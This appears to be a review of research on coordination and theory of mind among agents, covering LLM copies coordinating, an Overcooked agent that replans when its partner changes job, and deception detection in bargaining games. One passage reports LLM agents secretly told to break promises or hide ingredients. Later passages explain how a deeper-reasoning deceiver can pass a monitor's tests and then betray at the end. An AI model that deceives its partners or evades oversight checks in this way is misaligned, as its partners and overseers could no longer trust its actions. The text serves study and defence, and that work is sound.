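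When the agents had to choose the same target, two agents that made no predictions did best. If both find the same target most obvious, each should choose it however deeply it reasons, so predicting the other's choice adds only a risk of error. After the first step, predictions were right 92 per cent of the time in this version, but only 31 per cent of the time in the version where the agents had to divide the targets and needed predictions to do so.

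Yuan and colleagues also proved a limit on how well identical agents can coordinate. If two agents choose independently among eight targets with the same probabilities, they pick the same one at least an eighth of the time. This minimum rises as the number of targets left falls to six, four and then two, so their chance of finishing in the minimum four steps is at most 7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2, or about 27 per cent. With two options, such agents can choose differently at most half the time. The Hedge pair's 4/9 in the first round is close to that limit.

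In the solution Yuan and colleagues propose, each agent works out from the shared scene how the team should divide the work, then takes the part that goes with its own label, without predicting what its partner will do. At temperature 0, pairs using this method without labels divided all the targets in 0.7 per cent of runs. The labels "A0" and "A1" raised this to 92.7 per cent, and "Leader" and "Follower" raised it to 100 per cent. Agents that had labels but did not reason about the division never finished at that temperature.

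Copies of a model can also fail by assuming an agreement that does not exist. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which Alice sees either a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. The pair scores 10 if he is right and −10 if he is wrong. Alice can show him the animal, which lowers their score by 5, or signal with a light, which doesn't lower it, but they have never agreed what the light means. If Bob reads the signal correctly with probability *q* and always guesses, signalling has an expected score of 20*q* − 10. Showing him the animal scores 5, so Alice should signal only if *q* is above 0.75.

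Many models signalled anyway. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro turned the light on to mean "cat" and GPT-5.2 took it to mean "dog", and each treated its own reading as the natural one. When the researchers told GPT-5.2 that its partner was an identical copy, it showed the animal in about 5 per cent of cases, down from 75 per cent. It now turned the light on for both animals, so its partner could not use the light to tell them apart.

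More reasoning did not reliably help. Claude Opus 5 showed the animal 0 per cent of the time at low effort, 13 per cent at medium and 74 per cent at high, but GPT-5.6 Sol did so only 11 per cent of the time even at high effort. GPT-5 mini's average score fell from 3.2 at low effort to 0.9 at high. Hayler and colleagues found that with more effort, the smaller models were more likely to imagine a shared convention and assume their partner would follow it.

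Telling agents to avoid arbitrary conventions made GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast show the animal every time. But some tasks need an arbitrary choice of who goes first, such as one where two agents have to cross a bridge that collapses if both stay on it for more than one turn. With the same instruction, Grok 4.1 Fast's failure rate on this task rose from 14 to 30 per cent, as each agent waited for the other to step on. Hayler and colleagues cite a 2024 video in which two Waymo self-driving cars meet at a narrow passage and each holds back to let the other through.

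## A kitchen partner who changes plan: when a correct model does not help

An agent can predict its partner correctly and still get in the way if it keeps following a plan it chose before the prediction changed. Goel, Ellendula and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination*, built a language-model agent that drops its plan when its partner does something unexpected. They compare an agent that keeps an outdated plan to a student who realises that a professor has changed the direction of a joint project but continues an analysis that nobody needs any more.

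The agent was tested in a version of Overcooked in which two cooks make burritos without talking to each other. A burrito needs boiled rice, a tortilla, and either steak or mushroom, and one of the cooks has to wash the plates. The language model picks one of 27 skills, and an ordinary program then carries it out, which can take up to 30 steps. Normally the agent calls the language model again only when the skill ends, and by then the partner may have moved on.

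### Working out the partner's job

The agent sorts its partner's behaviour into six jobs: preparing meat or mushrooms, preparing rice, handling plates, assembling burritos, serving, and passing items. It starts with a probability for each job based on what the partner has already finished:

P(job) = (times finished + 1) / (all jobs finished + 6).

If the partner has finished preparing rice three times and handling plates once, rice starts at 0.4, plates at 0.2 and the other four jobs at 0.1 each.

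The agent then applies Bayes' rule to each action it sees. It does not know how the partner chooses its steps, so it assumes that the partner would carry out a job the way the agent's own program would. Suppose the partner steps towards the rice dispenser, and this step has a probability of 0.8 for a cook preparing rice and 0.2 for a cook doing anything else. The probability that the partner is preparing rice rises from 0.4 to 0.4 × 0.8 / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.73.

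This model is sub-intentional, since it only matches the partner to a routine, so the agent is at depth 1.

### When to drop a plan

The agent interrupts its own skill only if all of these conditions hold:

- The partner's latest behaviour had a probability below 0.04 under the job that the agent thought most likely.
- That job had been the most likely one for at least three updates.
- Its probability was at least 0.65.
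- The agent is in the middle of a skill.
- The six-step waiting period after its last interruption is over.

The agent checks these conditions before it updates its belief. If it updated first, the belief could shift to a job that explains the new action, and the action would no longer look surprising.

Suppose the agent is on its way to wash plates because it thinks its partner is preparing rice. The partner's next two steps fit every job equally well, so the agent still puts the probability that its partner is preparing rice at 0.73. Then the partner turns towards the sink.

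| Partner's job | Probability before | Chance of turning to the sink | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rice | 0.73 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Plates | 0.09 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| The other four together | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

The chance of 0.02 is below the threshold and the other conditions hold, so the agent stops. The language model receives the new probabilities and can choose to prepare the rice itself.

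The test depends only on the partner's behaviour, not on whether the agent's own plan is still useful. An agent chopping meat would have stopped in the same way, although chopping meat is useful alongside either job. The test can also miss a change that makes the agent's plan useless. When the partner visibly finishes a job, the agent resets to its starting probabilities and begins counting stable updates again. So if the partner finishes the rice and then walks to the sink, the agent usually has no confident estimate for that move to contradict, and it keeps washing plates until its skill ends.

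Another problem is that the formula, as Goel and colleagues write it, multiplies the probabilities of up to ten recent actions. If ten actions each had a probability of 0.7, the product would be 0.028, so a partner who behaves much as expected could still fall below the threshold. The agent rarely interrupted itself in practice, so its program probably predicts most steps with near certainty or tests fewer steps at a time.

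### Twelve partners in three kitchens

Goel and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train 12 partners with different preferences. Four varied in their preferences for plating and washing, four for chopping and putting rice in the pot, and four for fetching mushrooms and rice. One partner, for example, gained 20 points for washing and lost 30 for plating. The partners switched between jobs during a game, but their preferences and strategies never changed.

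The cooks worked in three kitchens, called Open, Ring and Forced Coordination. In Forced Coordination, each cook depends heavily on the other. The researchers ran the agent with GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, and neither model was consistently better. They mainly compared the agent with *ProAgent* (2023), a language-model planner for Overcooked that does not interrupt a skill when its partner changes job.

They measured the "belief–action gap". This is the fraction of decisions where the agent chose or continued a skill that did not fit, out of all those where it had correctly identified its partner's job.

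| | Open | Ring | Forced Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's job identified, new agent | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Partner's job identified, ProAgent | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Belief–action gap, new agent | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| Belief–action gap, ProAgent | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| Both cooks doing the same job, new agent | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Both cooks doing the same job, ProAgent | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.41 |

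In the Open kitchen, the new agent halved the gap without predicting its partner any better. However, the figures given for ProAgent may come from the new agent with interruptions switched off. An appendix labels them that way, and the differences match that comparison exactly. If the appendix is right, the two agents identified jobs equally well because they used the same method. The result would then be good evidence that interruptions narrow the gap, but not evidence about ProAgent.

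The measure also favours an agent that avoids its partner's job. The researchers decided in advance which jobs go together, whatever the state of the kitchen, and they always count two cooks doing the same job as a failure. But that may sometimes be the right choice, for example when the kitchen needs more rice.

The scores are less flattering. These are averages over the three groups of partners, with GPT-4o as the language model where there is one.

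| Agent | Open | Ring | Forced Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| New agent | 1,097 | 467 | 14 |
| ProAgent | 556 | 248 | 3 |
| Hypothetical Minds | 486 | 284 | 4 |
| GAMMA | 747 | 879 | 55 |
| TALENTS | 904 | 1,064 | 42 |

GAMMA and TALENTS are reinforcement-learning agents that trained on this game with many computer-generated partners. At least one of them beat the new agent in seven of the nine combinations of kitchen and partner group. Goel and colleagues attribute this to the language model's planning. They also write that their agent outperformed all the other language-model agents, but in the Open kitchen, with the partners who varied in chopping and potting, its GPT-4o version scored 337, lower than ProAgent (388) and Hypothetical Minds (369).

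Interruptions clearly narrowed the gap in five of the seven settings but clearly raised the score in only two, both in the Open kitchen, where they added 343 and 310 points. With the chopping and potting partners in the Open kitchen, the gap fell from 0.39 to 0.24, but the 74-point gain in score could easily be chance. In Forced Coordination, interruptions added about 2 points. Acting on a correct prediction helps little if the agent cannot carry out the new plan well.

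With the plating and washing partners in the Open kitchen, simpler rules for interrupting the agent scored about as well but interrupted it much more often.

| The agent replans when | Interruptions per game | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The partner contradicts a confident estimate | 2 | 1,533 |
| Ten steps have passed | 43 | 1,490 |
| A second language model recommends it | 119 | 1,480 |
| The partner finishes a job or holds a relevant item | 169 | 1,510 |

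In some other settings, a simpler rule scored higher. With the chopping and potting partners, replanning every ten steps scored 515, while the new agent scored 337. The new agent also saves fewer language-model calls than it appears to in the table. A game lasts 2,400 steps and a skill lasts at most 30, so the agent has to choose a skill at least 80 times even if it never interrupts one.

### Predicting a partner and adapting to it

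Goel and colleagues took the idea of a gap between belief and action from Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, who distinguish two kinds of theory of mind. Literal theory of mind is the ability to predict what others will do. Functional theory of mind is the ability to adapt to them, which Riemer and colleagues measure by regret:

regret = Σ (payoff of the best possible strategy − payoff received),

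where the sum runs over all the rounds.

Language models played 100 rounds of rock–paper–scissors against an opponent that always made the same move. A win scored 1 point and a loss scored −1. A player who works out the opponent's strategy can win almost every round, while a player who chooses at random averages 0 points and has a regret of 1 per round.

| Player | Moves predicted correctly | Regret per round if it had acted on its predictions | Actual regret per round |
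|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.05 | 0.97 |

Llama 2 correctly predicted its opponent's next move nearly every time, but did hardly better than chance. The Nash equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors is to play all three moves equally often, at random. No opponent can exploit a player who does this, but the player will do no better than chance on average, even against someone who always plays rock.

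Better predictions would not have solved the problem. Even when the researchers gave the newer Llama 3 its opponent's actual next move, its regret was 0.24, almost three times that of the simple program, which had to learn the payoffs for itself.

Riemer and colleagues conclude that most theory-of-mind benchmarks for language models are broken. In these tests, the model usually answers questions, such as where a character will look for an object that somebody moved while she was away. We can assume that a person who answers correctly would also use this knowledge when dealing with her. But a language model may use unrelated reasoning to answer the question and to choose how to act, so a test has to include the action.

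An agent can also do well without predicting its opponent accurately. A reasoning model based on DeepSeek-R1 had a regret of only 0.07 against opponents that repeated one move, although it predicted just 64 per cent of their moves. It did much worse against an opponent that reacted to its play, with a regret of 0.91.

Riemer and colleagues accept that an agent in a closed system of ideal players should play the equilibrium, because a player who adapts to its opponent can be exploited. But they point out that language models mostly deal with people and programs that are far from ideal.

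Their gap differs somewhat from the one that Goel and colleagues narrowed. Llama 2 chose a new move every round, but chose badly. The burrito cook may choose well when it consults its language model, but fail to consult it in time. Interruptions can fix that delay but can't improve the choices themselves, which may be why the gap never fell below 0.17 in any setting.

Newer models show a less consistent pattern. *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models household tasks in which each agent had private information and could send only a few messages. No model completed any of the hard tasks in all three attempts, although the models correctly answered 45 per cent of questions about what their partners knew. In many failures, an agent had a fact that its partner needed but sent it too late or to the wrong agent.

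But the researchers generated these tasks mainly from examples that leading models had failed, so low completion rates were likely. On the standard tasks, Gemini Flash succeeded in 42.5 per cent of attempts but answered only 27.5 per cent of the questions correctly. This supports the view that neither ability guarantees the other, but not the stronger claim that models always answer questions better than they complete tasks.

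### Other ways to keep up with a partner

The burrito agent can recognise only the six jobs on its list. Cross, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothetical Minds*, avoid a fixed list by having a language model write its own descriptions of the partner, such as "always plays rock". The model predicts the partner's next move from each description, and the agent updates the description's score *V* by

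*V* ← *V* + 0.3 (*r* − *V*),

where *r* is 1 if the prediction was right and −1 if it was wrong. The agent relies on a description once its score passes 0.7, and shows the best ones to the language model so that it can improve them. Until a description passes, the agent uses the newest one.

A description that starts at 0 passes after four correct predictions in a row, which raise its score to 0.30, 0.51, 0.66 and then 0.76. One wrong prediction then cuts the score to 0.23. Even a perfect score of 1 would fall to 0.4, so any error temporarily disqualifies a description. The agent therefore notices a change of plan quickly but is intolerant of mistakes. If a partner follows its strategy 80 per cent of the time, the correct description has an average score of 0.6, which is too low to pass.

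Cross and colleagues tested the agent with GPT-4 in four games, with 30 sets of partners. It beat the other language-model agents in most cases and trained agents in three of the four games. The exception was a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where the agent read its partners well but wasted time walking to distant resources. It still handled some difficult partners skilfully. When a partner started by defecting, the agent defected in return until the partner cooperated, and then forgave it.

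*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) introduced TALENTS, which learns partner types from recorded games. It groups similar strategies and trains a response to each group. With a new partner, it weights the groups using fixed share. This method resembles the Hedge rule but also moves a little weight back to every group after each round, so that no group is ever ruled out.

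The same idea would help Liz, who needed six missed meetings to adjust when Robert stopped liking coffee. If she also split a tenth of her belief equally between the two types after each visit, she would need only three.

Ad hoc teamwork means adapting to an unfamiliar partner without prior arrangement. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) traces research on it back to 2005. It remains difficult for trained agents too. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) compared agents' first 20 episodes with a partner with their last 20 and found little improvement on average.

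Language models may do better if they write a complete strategy in advance. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026), models wrote programs to play a newer version of Overcooked. The programs achieved the best results so far with unfamiliar partners, including on tasks where the partners had to settle on a convention during play. So the poor planning that held back the burrito cook may be a weakness of older models that choose one skill at a time, not of language models in general.

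### A partner who feigns a plan

None of the 12 burrito partners had a reason to mislead the agent, because both cooks wanted to deliver burritos. According to *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026), the great majority of research on ad hoc teamwork makes a similar assumption by giving all teammates the same reward function.

Suppose instead that the partner gains by wasting the agent's time. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (2021) describes deceptive planning as goal recognition in reverse. An action is deceptive if it leaves the observer thinking some other goal is at least as likely as the real one. Every route has a last deceptive point, after which the observer considers the real goal the most likely.

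If the partner always meant to go to the sink, its steps towards the rice dispenser were deceptive, and turning round revealed its real goal. The burrito agent would respond quickly and sensibly, exactly as it would to a partner who had changed its mind. But it remembers only which jobs the partner has finished, so it would learn nothing about the partner's honesty, and the same trick could work again. The waiting period allows an interruption every seven steps, or about 340 times in a game, although a deceiver would also have to rebuild the agent's confidence each time.

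A partner whose actions never reveal its deception could do more damage. If it keeps moving like a cook preparing rice but never finishes, no action contradicts the agent's estimate, so the agent stays confident, leaves the rice to the partner and does not interrupt itself. The language model might detect the empty pot the next time it chooses a skill, but none of the six jobs describes a partner who is only pretending. Hypothetical Minds could write that description, but would rely on it only after it had predicted the partner correctly about four times.

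Heo, Kim and Suh (2026) tested a similar case in *Bad Apples in the Kitchen*. They put four language-model agents in an Overcooked kitchen with a chat channel and secretly instructed one to misbehave about 30 per cent of the time. One kind of misbehaving agent promised to do a job and then did something else. Another left ingredients on out-of-the-way tables.

The other agents named the culprit in at least 88 per cent of games, but this was not enough to repair the damage. Teams recovered better when the same message also described what was wrong in the kitchen. This happened in 61 per cent of games with the promise-breaker and 31 per cent with the agent that misplaced ingredients. A broken promise is easy to check against the state of the pot, while a misplaced tomato causes trouble only several steps later. In games with the promise-breaker, agents made almost half of the corrections by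 changing their own plans to cover the missing work.

Heo and colleagues then told the agents to look for whoever was causing problems. With the agent that misplaced ingredients, the average rose from 2.7 soups to 4.8. With no culprit, it fell from 8.0 to 5.0 because the agents blamed each other for ordinary delays and stopped work to argue. If these are the only two possibilities, telling agents to look for a culprit increases the expected number of soups only when the chance that there is one is above 3.0 / (3.0 + 2.1), or about 59 per cent.

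A designer could also prepare for bad partners before the game starts. In *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025) train an agent against the mix of partners that is worst for it. This improves the agent's guaranteed performance when it does not know whom it will meet. The agent does not rely on a single guess about its partner, but it is protected only against the kinds of partner the designer included in training.

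## The repeated ultimatum game: detecting a partner who reasons more deeply

The burrito cook replans when its partner contradicts a confident estimate, but a partner that can predict the agent's beliefs can avoid contradicting them. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026), in *ℵ-IPOMDP*, studied this kind of deception in a bargaining game and built a defence against it. The ℵ (aleph) stands for all the partners an agent has no model of. The defended agent notices when none of its models fits its partner, then acts in a way that makes deceiving it unprofitable, without trying to work out what the partner is planning.

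### Why a shallow agent cannot model a deeper one

The players are I-POMDP agents, and each keeps a list of partner types one level shallower than itself. Suppose a receiver at depth 1 bargains with a sender at depth 2. The sender's type includes its beliefs about the receiver, including the receiver's list of possible senders. If the receiver added this sender to its list, the list would contain a sender whose beliefs contain the list, and so on without end.

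The receiver could model this sender by reasoning to depth 3, but it still couldn't model a depth-4 sender. It could also keep a list of suspicious behaviours, such as "opens generously, then turns mean", without modelling the reasons behind them. That would work until the sender learned what was on the list and chose a different trick.

### Posing as a random sender

In each of 12 rounds, the sender gets 1 unit of money and offers the receiver a share, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. If the receiver accepts, the sender keeps the rest. If the receiver refuses, neither gets anything.

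The receiver considers three types of sender, all at depth 0:

- A random sender makes all 11 possible offers with equal probability, whatever the receiver does.
- A sender with a threshold of 0.1 wants to keep at least 0.1 for itself, so the receiver can push its offers up to 0.9.
- A sender with a threshold of 0.5 wants to keep at least half.

Both threshold senders make a first offer close to 0. They raise their offer after a refusal and never raise it after an acceptance. The receiver should therefore refuse until the offers stop rising. With a random sender, refusing has no effect on later offers, so the receiver should accept every offer.

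A sender at depth 2 can work this out. It also has a threshold of 0.1 or 0.5, but it gains by making the receiver think it is random.

The next table is an illustration, not a run from the paper. It assumes that the three types start equally likely and that the receiver accepts every offer. The threshold senders follow the looser choice rule from the tiger game, set so that each extra 0.1 makes an offer about 2.7 times less likely.

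| Round | Offer | Chance from a random sender | Chance from each threshold sender | Receiver's probability for "random" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.091 | 0.004 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.091 | 0.233 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.091 | 0 | 1 |

The opening offer is about 21 times as likely to come from a random sender as from either type of threshold sender. The low offer in round 2 is evidence for a threshold sender, but too weak to outweigh the opening offer. In round 3 the sender offers slightly more than the receiver has just accepted, which a threshold sender never does. The receiver's probabilities for both threshold types drop to zero, and Bayesian updating can't raise them again, so the sender can make low offers for the rest of the game.

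If the sender had kept offering 0.1 instead of raising the offer slightly, the probability of "random" would have fallen to 0.58 in round 3 and 0.32 in round 4.

In the simulations, the depth-2 sender opened fairly high and then cut its offers sharply, and the receiver mistook it for a random sender throughout. A sender with a threshold of 0.1 kept 40 per cent more than the receiver expected, and one with a threshold of 0.5 kept 70 per cent more. A random sender keeps half on average, so the depth-2 senders kept roughly 0.70 and 0.85 of each unit, respectively.

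### Four conditions for deception

Alon and colleagues propose four conditions that a plan must meet to count as deceptive.

| Condition | What it requires | In the ultimatum game |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive compatibility | The plan is worth at least as much to the deceiver as any other | Later savings repay the generous opening |
| Epistemic manipulation | For some rounds, the victim gives a wrong type at least as much probability as the true one | The receiver thinks the sender is random |
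| Behavioural causality | The false belief makes the victim choose worse than it would if it saw through the trick | The receiver accepts offers it should refuse |
| Cognitive dominance | The deceiver reasons more deeply than the victim | The sender is at depth 2, the receiver at depth 1 |

The condition on false beliefs is easy to meet. The victim never considers the full type of a partner who reasons more deeply, so it always gives that type a probability of zero, even if the partner is honest. Alon and colleagues therefore also apply the condition to the partner's fixed characteristics alone, such as its threshold. Even then, the condition holds before the first offer if all the types start equally likely. Deception is mainly distinguished from honest play by the accompanying requirement that the deceiver intends the victim to hold the belief and knows it to be false.

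The condition on behaviour rules out some successful lies. For example, robot 1 invented a distant goal to get out of a job, but robot 2 did the job whether or not it believed the story, so the lie did not make robot 2 choose worse.

A victim also cannot calculate how it would have acted if it had seen through the trick. Alon and colleagues therefore estimate its loss as

estimated regret = reward received − reward expected.

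A negative value can also come from bad luck. Twelve offers from a truly random sender add up to 6 on average, but about one time in six they add up to 4.9 or less.

The requirement that the deceiver reason more deeply than the victim is the most doubtful of the four. Alon and colleagues cite poker as a standard example of deception, but bluffing works between players who reason equally deeply. Suppose two players each put 1 unit in a pot. The first player draws a card that is equally likely to win or lose, and only she sees it. She can give up or bet another unit. If she bets, her opponent can match the bet or fold.

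In equilibrium, she bets on every winning card and a third of the losing ones, and her opponent matches two thirds of her bets. She gains 1/3 of a unit per hand on average. If she never bluffed, an opponent who knew this would fold whenever she bet, and her average gain would be 0. Even if her opponent knows exactly how often she bluffs, he can't tell which bets are bluffs. When he sees a bet, he gives her a 3/4 chance of holding a winning card, so he sometimes folds when he would have won.

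This bluff creates a false belief and benefits the bluffer even though both players reason equally deeply. Her advantage is that she has seen the card. The paper measures regret by comparing a victim with a version of itself that reasons more deeply. By this measure her opponent has no regret, because a deeper reasoner would do no better here. The four conditions therefore define only the kind of deception that deeper reasoning would expose.

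How deeply people reason may also depend on their role. Teo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Leave a trace*, had people act as suspects hiding what they had done or as detectives judging them. Suspects changed their behaviour skilfully, but detectives mainly became less certain. If people find it easier to plan a deception than to see through one, a deceiver can have the advantage over an equally capable person. The researchers note that the detectives' uncertainty has other possible explanations.

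### Two tests and an alarm

Alon and colleagues compare the defence to ants guarding a colony against a parasite that looks like an ant. The guards may not recognise the parasite, but they can notice that it eats without working. Similarly, the receiver uses two tests after every round to check whether the sender still behaves like each type on its list.

The behaviour test asks whether the sender's offers are typical of the type. If a type always chooses with the same probabilities, the receiver can compare them with how often the sender has taken each action *a*:

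|observed frequency of *a* − expected probability of *a*| ≤ δ · expected probability of *a*.

This does not work for a type whose offers depend on earlier rounds. For such types, the receiver simulates 200 sequences of offers and compresses each one with gzip, a file-compression program. Repetitive sequences shrink more than varied ones. The receiver also compresses the sender's real offers, and the type passes if their compressed size lies between the δ and 1 − δ percentiles of the simulated sizes.

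In the reward test, the receiver simulates how much it would have earned in total with each type and checks whether its actual total lies between the ω and 1 − ω percentiles. A total that is too high also fails, although Alon and colleagues note that a designer could remove the upper limit.

A larger setting makes both percentile tests stricter. At 0.1, the middle 80 per cent of simulated results pass, and at 0.3 only the middle 40 per cent do. If the receiver accepts every offer, the approximate totals that pass for a random sender are as follows.

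| Rounds played | Average total | Passes with ω = 0.1 | Passes with ω = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3.0 | 2.0 to 4.0 | 2.6 to 3.4 |
| 12 | 6.0 | 4.6 to 7.4 | 5.4 to 6.6 |

If the sender in the earlier illustration kept alternating between 0.1 and 0.2, the receiver would have only 1.2 after six rounds, so the random type would fail at either setting.

The receiver permanently rules out any type that fails a test, because the method assumes that partners never change type. As long as at least one type remains, it plays as before. When none remain, it concludes that its partner is none of the types it considered and stops using its beliefs to choose its actions.

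In the ultimatum game, the defended receiver then refuses every offer until the end, a strategy game theorists call a grim trigger. This leaves both players with nothing. A receiver that only maximised its payoff would rather take 0.1, so its threat to refuse would be empty. The defended receiver's threat is credible because its program refuses automatically, and the sender knows this from simulating the receiver. A sender that reasons too shallowly to predict the refusal would not be deterred.

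The threat also works only if the sender has enough to lose. To pass the reward test with ω = 0.3, a sender has to offer about 0.45 on average. A sender with a threshold of 0.1 then gains 0.45 a round above its threshold. If it offers 0.1 and sets off the alarm, it gains 0.8 once, which is less than it would gain from two rounds of passing. A sender with a threshold of 0.5 gains only 0.05 a round by passing. The same offer of 0.1 gains it 0.4, as much as eight rounds of passing, so it has much less reason to avoid the alarm.

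### Results with and without the defence

The simulations show the same difference between the two senders. The table gives the receiver's average reward per round.

| Sender | Without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Depth 2, threshold 0.1 | about 0.1 | higher with most settings, and about 0.2 with the best |
| Depth 2, threshold 0.5 | about 0.1 | lower, unless δ and ω are both 0.1 |
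| Random | about 0.5 | about 0.4 with lenient settings, and less with strict ones |

Alon and colleagues emphasise that the defence makes the outcome more equal. With δ = 0.1 and ω = 0.3, it reduced the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's by more than 40 per cent. With δ = 0.3, the sender with the lower threshold set off the alarm after six rounds, and the ratio was still lower than without the defence.

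However, a more equal outcome can still leave the receiver worse off. Against the sender with the higher threshold, the defence usually made both players poorer. The defence could still be worthwhile if senders can choose whom to bargain with, since they would have a reason to avoid defended receivers.

The reward test usually set off the alarm before the behaviour test did, but the behaviour test was more likely to set it off first when the limits on rewards were loose.

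Alon and colleagues assume that the sender knows exactly how both tests work. The sender still poses as random, but it varies its offers so that they don't compress too well and makes enough generous ones to keep the receiver's total within the limits. They describe this as a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it.

The sender now has to give up more to keep its disguise, even though the receiver still does not know the sender's type. To pass as random until the end with ω = 0.1, the sender has to give the receiver about 4.6 units over the game. A truly random sender would give 6 on average, so the receiver loses about 1.4 units to the deception.

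But the threat no longer deters the sender in the last round, when there are no later offers to refuse. A sender that has passed every earlier test can then offer zero. Alon and colleagues recommend preparing for such last-minute betrayals, and mention the witch in Hansel and Gretel, who is kind to the children in order to trap them.

### A bluffer meets a deeper player

The paper's appendix applies the defence to a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. A coin toss determines which of two payoff matrices is used for the next 12 rounds. The table shows what the row player wins from the column player.

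| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Matrix 1, top** | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| **Matrix 1, bottom** | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| **Matrix 2, top** | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| **Matrix 2, bottom** | 0 | 4 | 2 |

The row player sometimes knows which matrix applies, but the column player never does. Each sees the other's choices after every round, but neither learns the payoffs until the end.

Suppose matrix 1 applies and the row player knows it. At depth 0, the row player assumes that the column player chooses at random, so it plays top, which is worth 2 on average, rather than bottom, which is worth 2/3. A depth-1 column player takes this as a sign of matrix 1 and plays middle, so neither wins anything.

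A depth-2 row player opens with bottom instead. The column player concludes that matrix 2 applies and plays left, which loses it 4 points. In the simulations, the row player's payoff averaged 7 points more than the column player's. The gap would have been 8 points if the trick had worked every time.

A depth-3 column player recognises bottom as a bluff and plays right, winning 2 points a round. The row player has no model of an opponent that would do this, so it attributes the choices to random error and keeps bluffing.

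Alon and colleagues gave this row player the defence. Because the payoffs are hidden, only the behaviour test can work. The column player chooses the right-hand column far more often than a depth-1 player would, which sets off the alarm. The row player then uses minimax, choosing the action with the best worst case. The worst result is 0 for top and −2 for bottom, so it plays top, as an honest player would. The column player's best response is middle, and both get 0.

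A mistaken alarm does much less harm in this game. A row player loses the chance to bluff but can still get 0, while a receiver in the ultimatum game loses all its remaining income.

### False alarms and paranoia

A receiver that tests its partner for unusual behaviour will sometimes punish an honest partner that behaves unusually. The probability of a false alarm was lowest with δ and ω both at 0.1, but even then it was not far below one half for a random sender. With strict settings it came close to 1. Most false alarms early in the game came from the behaviour test, and later ones more often from the reward test.

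We should expect this many false alarms because each test excludes a fixed share of normal results by design, and the receiver repeats both tests every round without ever reinstating a type. A false alarm also has no benefit, because a random sender doesn't react to refusals.

The defence's best settings gained the receiver about 0.1 a round against the deceptive sender with a threshold of 0.1, but even lenient settings lost it about 0.1 a round with a random sender. On these figures, if the receiver met only these two kinds of sender, the defence would avoid a net loss only if deceivers were at least as common as random senders.

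Alon and colleagues suggest replacing the yes-or-no result with a score for how well each type fits, so that one odd offer would not end the game. If the players could communicate, the receiver could give a warning first. It could also respond to an alarm by reasoning more deeply, though this might lead to an arms race that takes a lot of computation.

Preparing deeper responses in advance would reduce the computation needed during play. *Orchestrating Level-K Policies Against Unknown Opponents in Partially-Observable Dynamic Games* (2026) studies an agent that has a library of responses to opponents at different depths and must choose among them during the game. The agent needs no alarm for depths the library covers, but an opponent could still reason more deeply than that.

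Deeper reasoning can also cause false suspicion. *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) uses the same ultimatum game with receivers who reason to different depths, and illustrates the problem with a friend who does not wave back at you in the street. The friend may not have seen you, may have decided to ignore you, or may have followed you there to upset you by pretending not to see you. Each explanation involves deeper reasoning by the friend than the one before.

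A depth-3 receiver knows that a deceiver might pose as a random sender, so it may suspect a sender that is in fact random. Suppose it starts by assigning a 10 per cent probability to deceit and expects a deceiver to offer either 0.1 or 0.2, with equal probability. A random sender makes each of these offers with probability 1/11, so each such offer multiplies the odds of deceit by 5.5. After two in a row, the probability of deceit is 77 per cent. Generous offers should lower it, unless the receiver takes them as part of the disguise.

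In the 2024 simulations, receivers that reasoned too deeply came to believe that innocent senders were trying to trick them, and lost money as a result. This happened only if they assumed the sender's actions were intentional. Alon, Schulz and colleagues suggest that paranoia may come from applying too much strategic reasoning to innocent behaviour, rather than from being unable to reason about other minds.

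The false alarms in the 2026 paper provide a different explanation, because a depth-1 receiver with an oversensitive test acts suspiciously without reasoning deeply. The two explanations should be distinguishable in people, since someone who reasons too deeply would have a detailed story about what the other person is plotting, while someone with an oversensitive test might sense only that something is wrong. Both papers use simulated agents, so neither shows which explanation fits patients.

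### Which games encourage deception

Deception requires a suitable game as well as a victim who reasons less deeply than the deceiver. Alon concludes in *Theory of Mind in Partially Observed, Mixed-Motive Games*, a 2026 summary of doctoral research, that deception arises when players have partly conflicting interests and one can influence what the other perceives. In the ultimatum game, the sender also needs a type worth imitating. If the receiver had never considered that the sender might be random, imitating a random sender would not have worked, although imitating another type might have.

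Alon's other main example is a buyer who wants one of two items. A seller who watches the buyer browse can work out which item the buyer prefers and charge more for it. A buyer who foresees this pretends to be interested in the other item. A seller who reasons even more deeply learns to ignore the buyer's behaviour. In *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences*, Alon, Schulz and colleagues describe both the distorted signals and the scepticism as emerging from agents that only maximise reward and model each other recursively, and are not programmed to lie or distrust.

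*On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (2026) proves that the extra payoff from deception can be arbitrarily large in some games and is zero in others. It can grow in proportion to the number of rounds even if the payoffs in each round are limited. In some games, no short repeating pattern of actions comes close to the best result, so a good deceiver might not produce the repetition that the gzip test detects.

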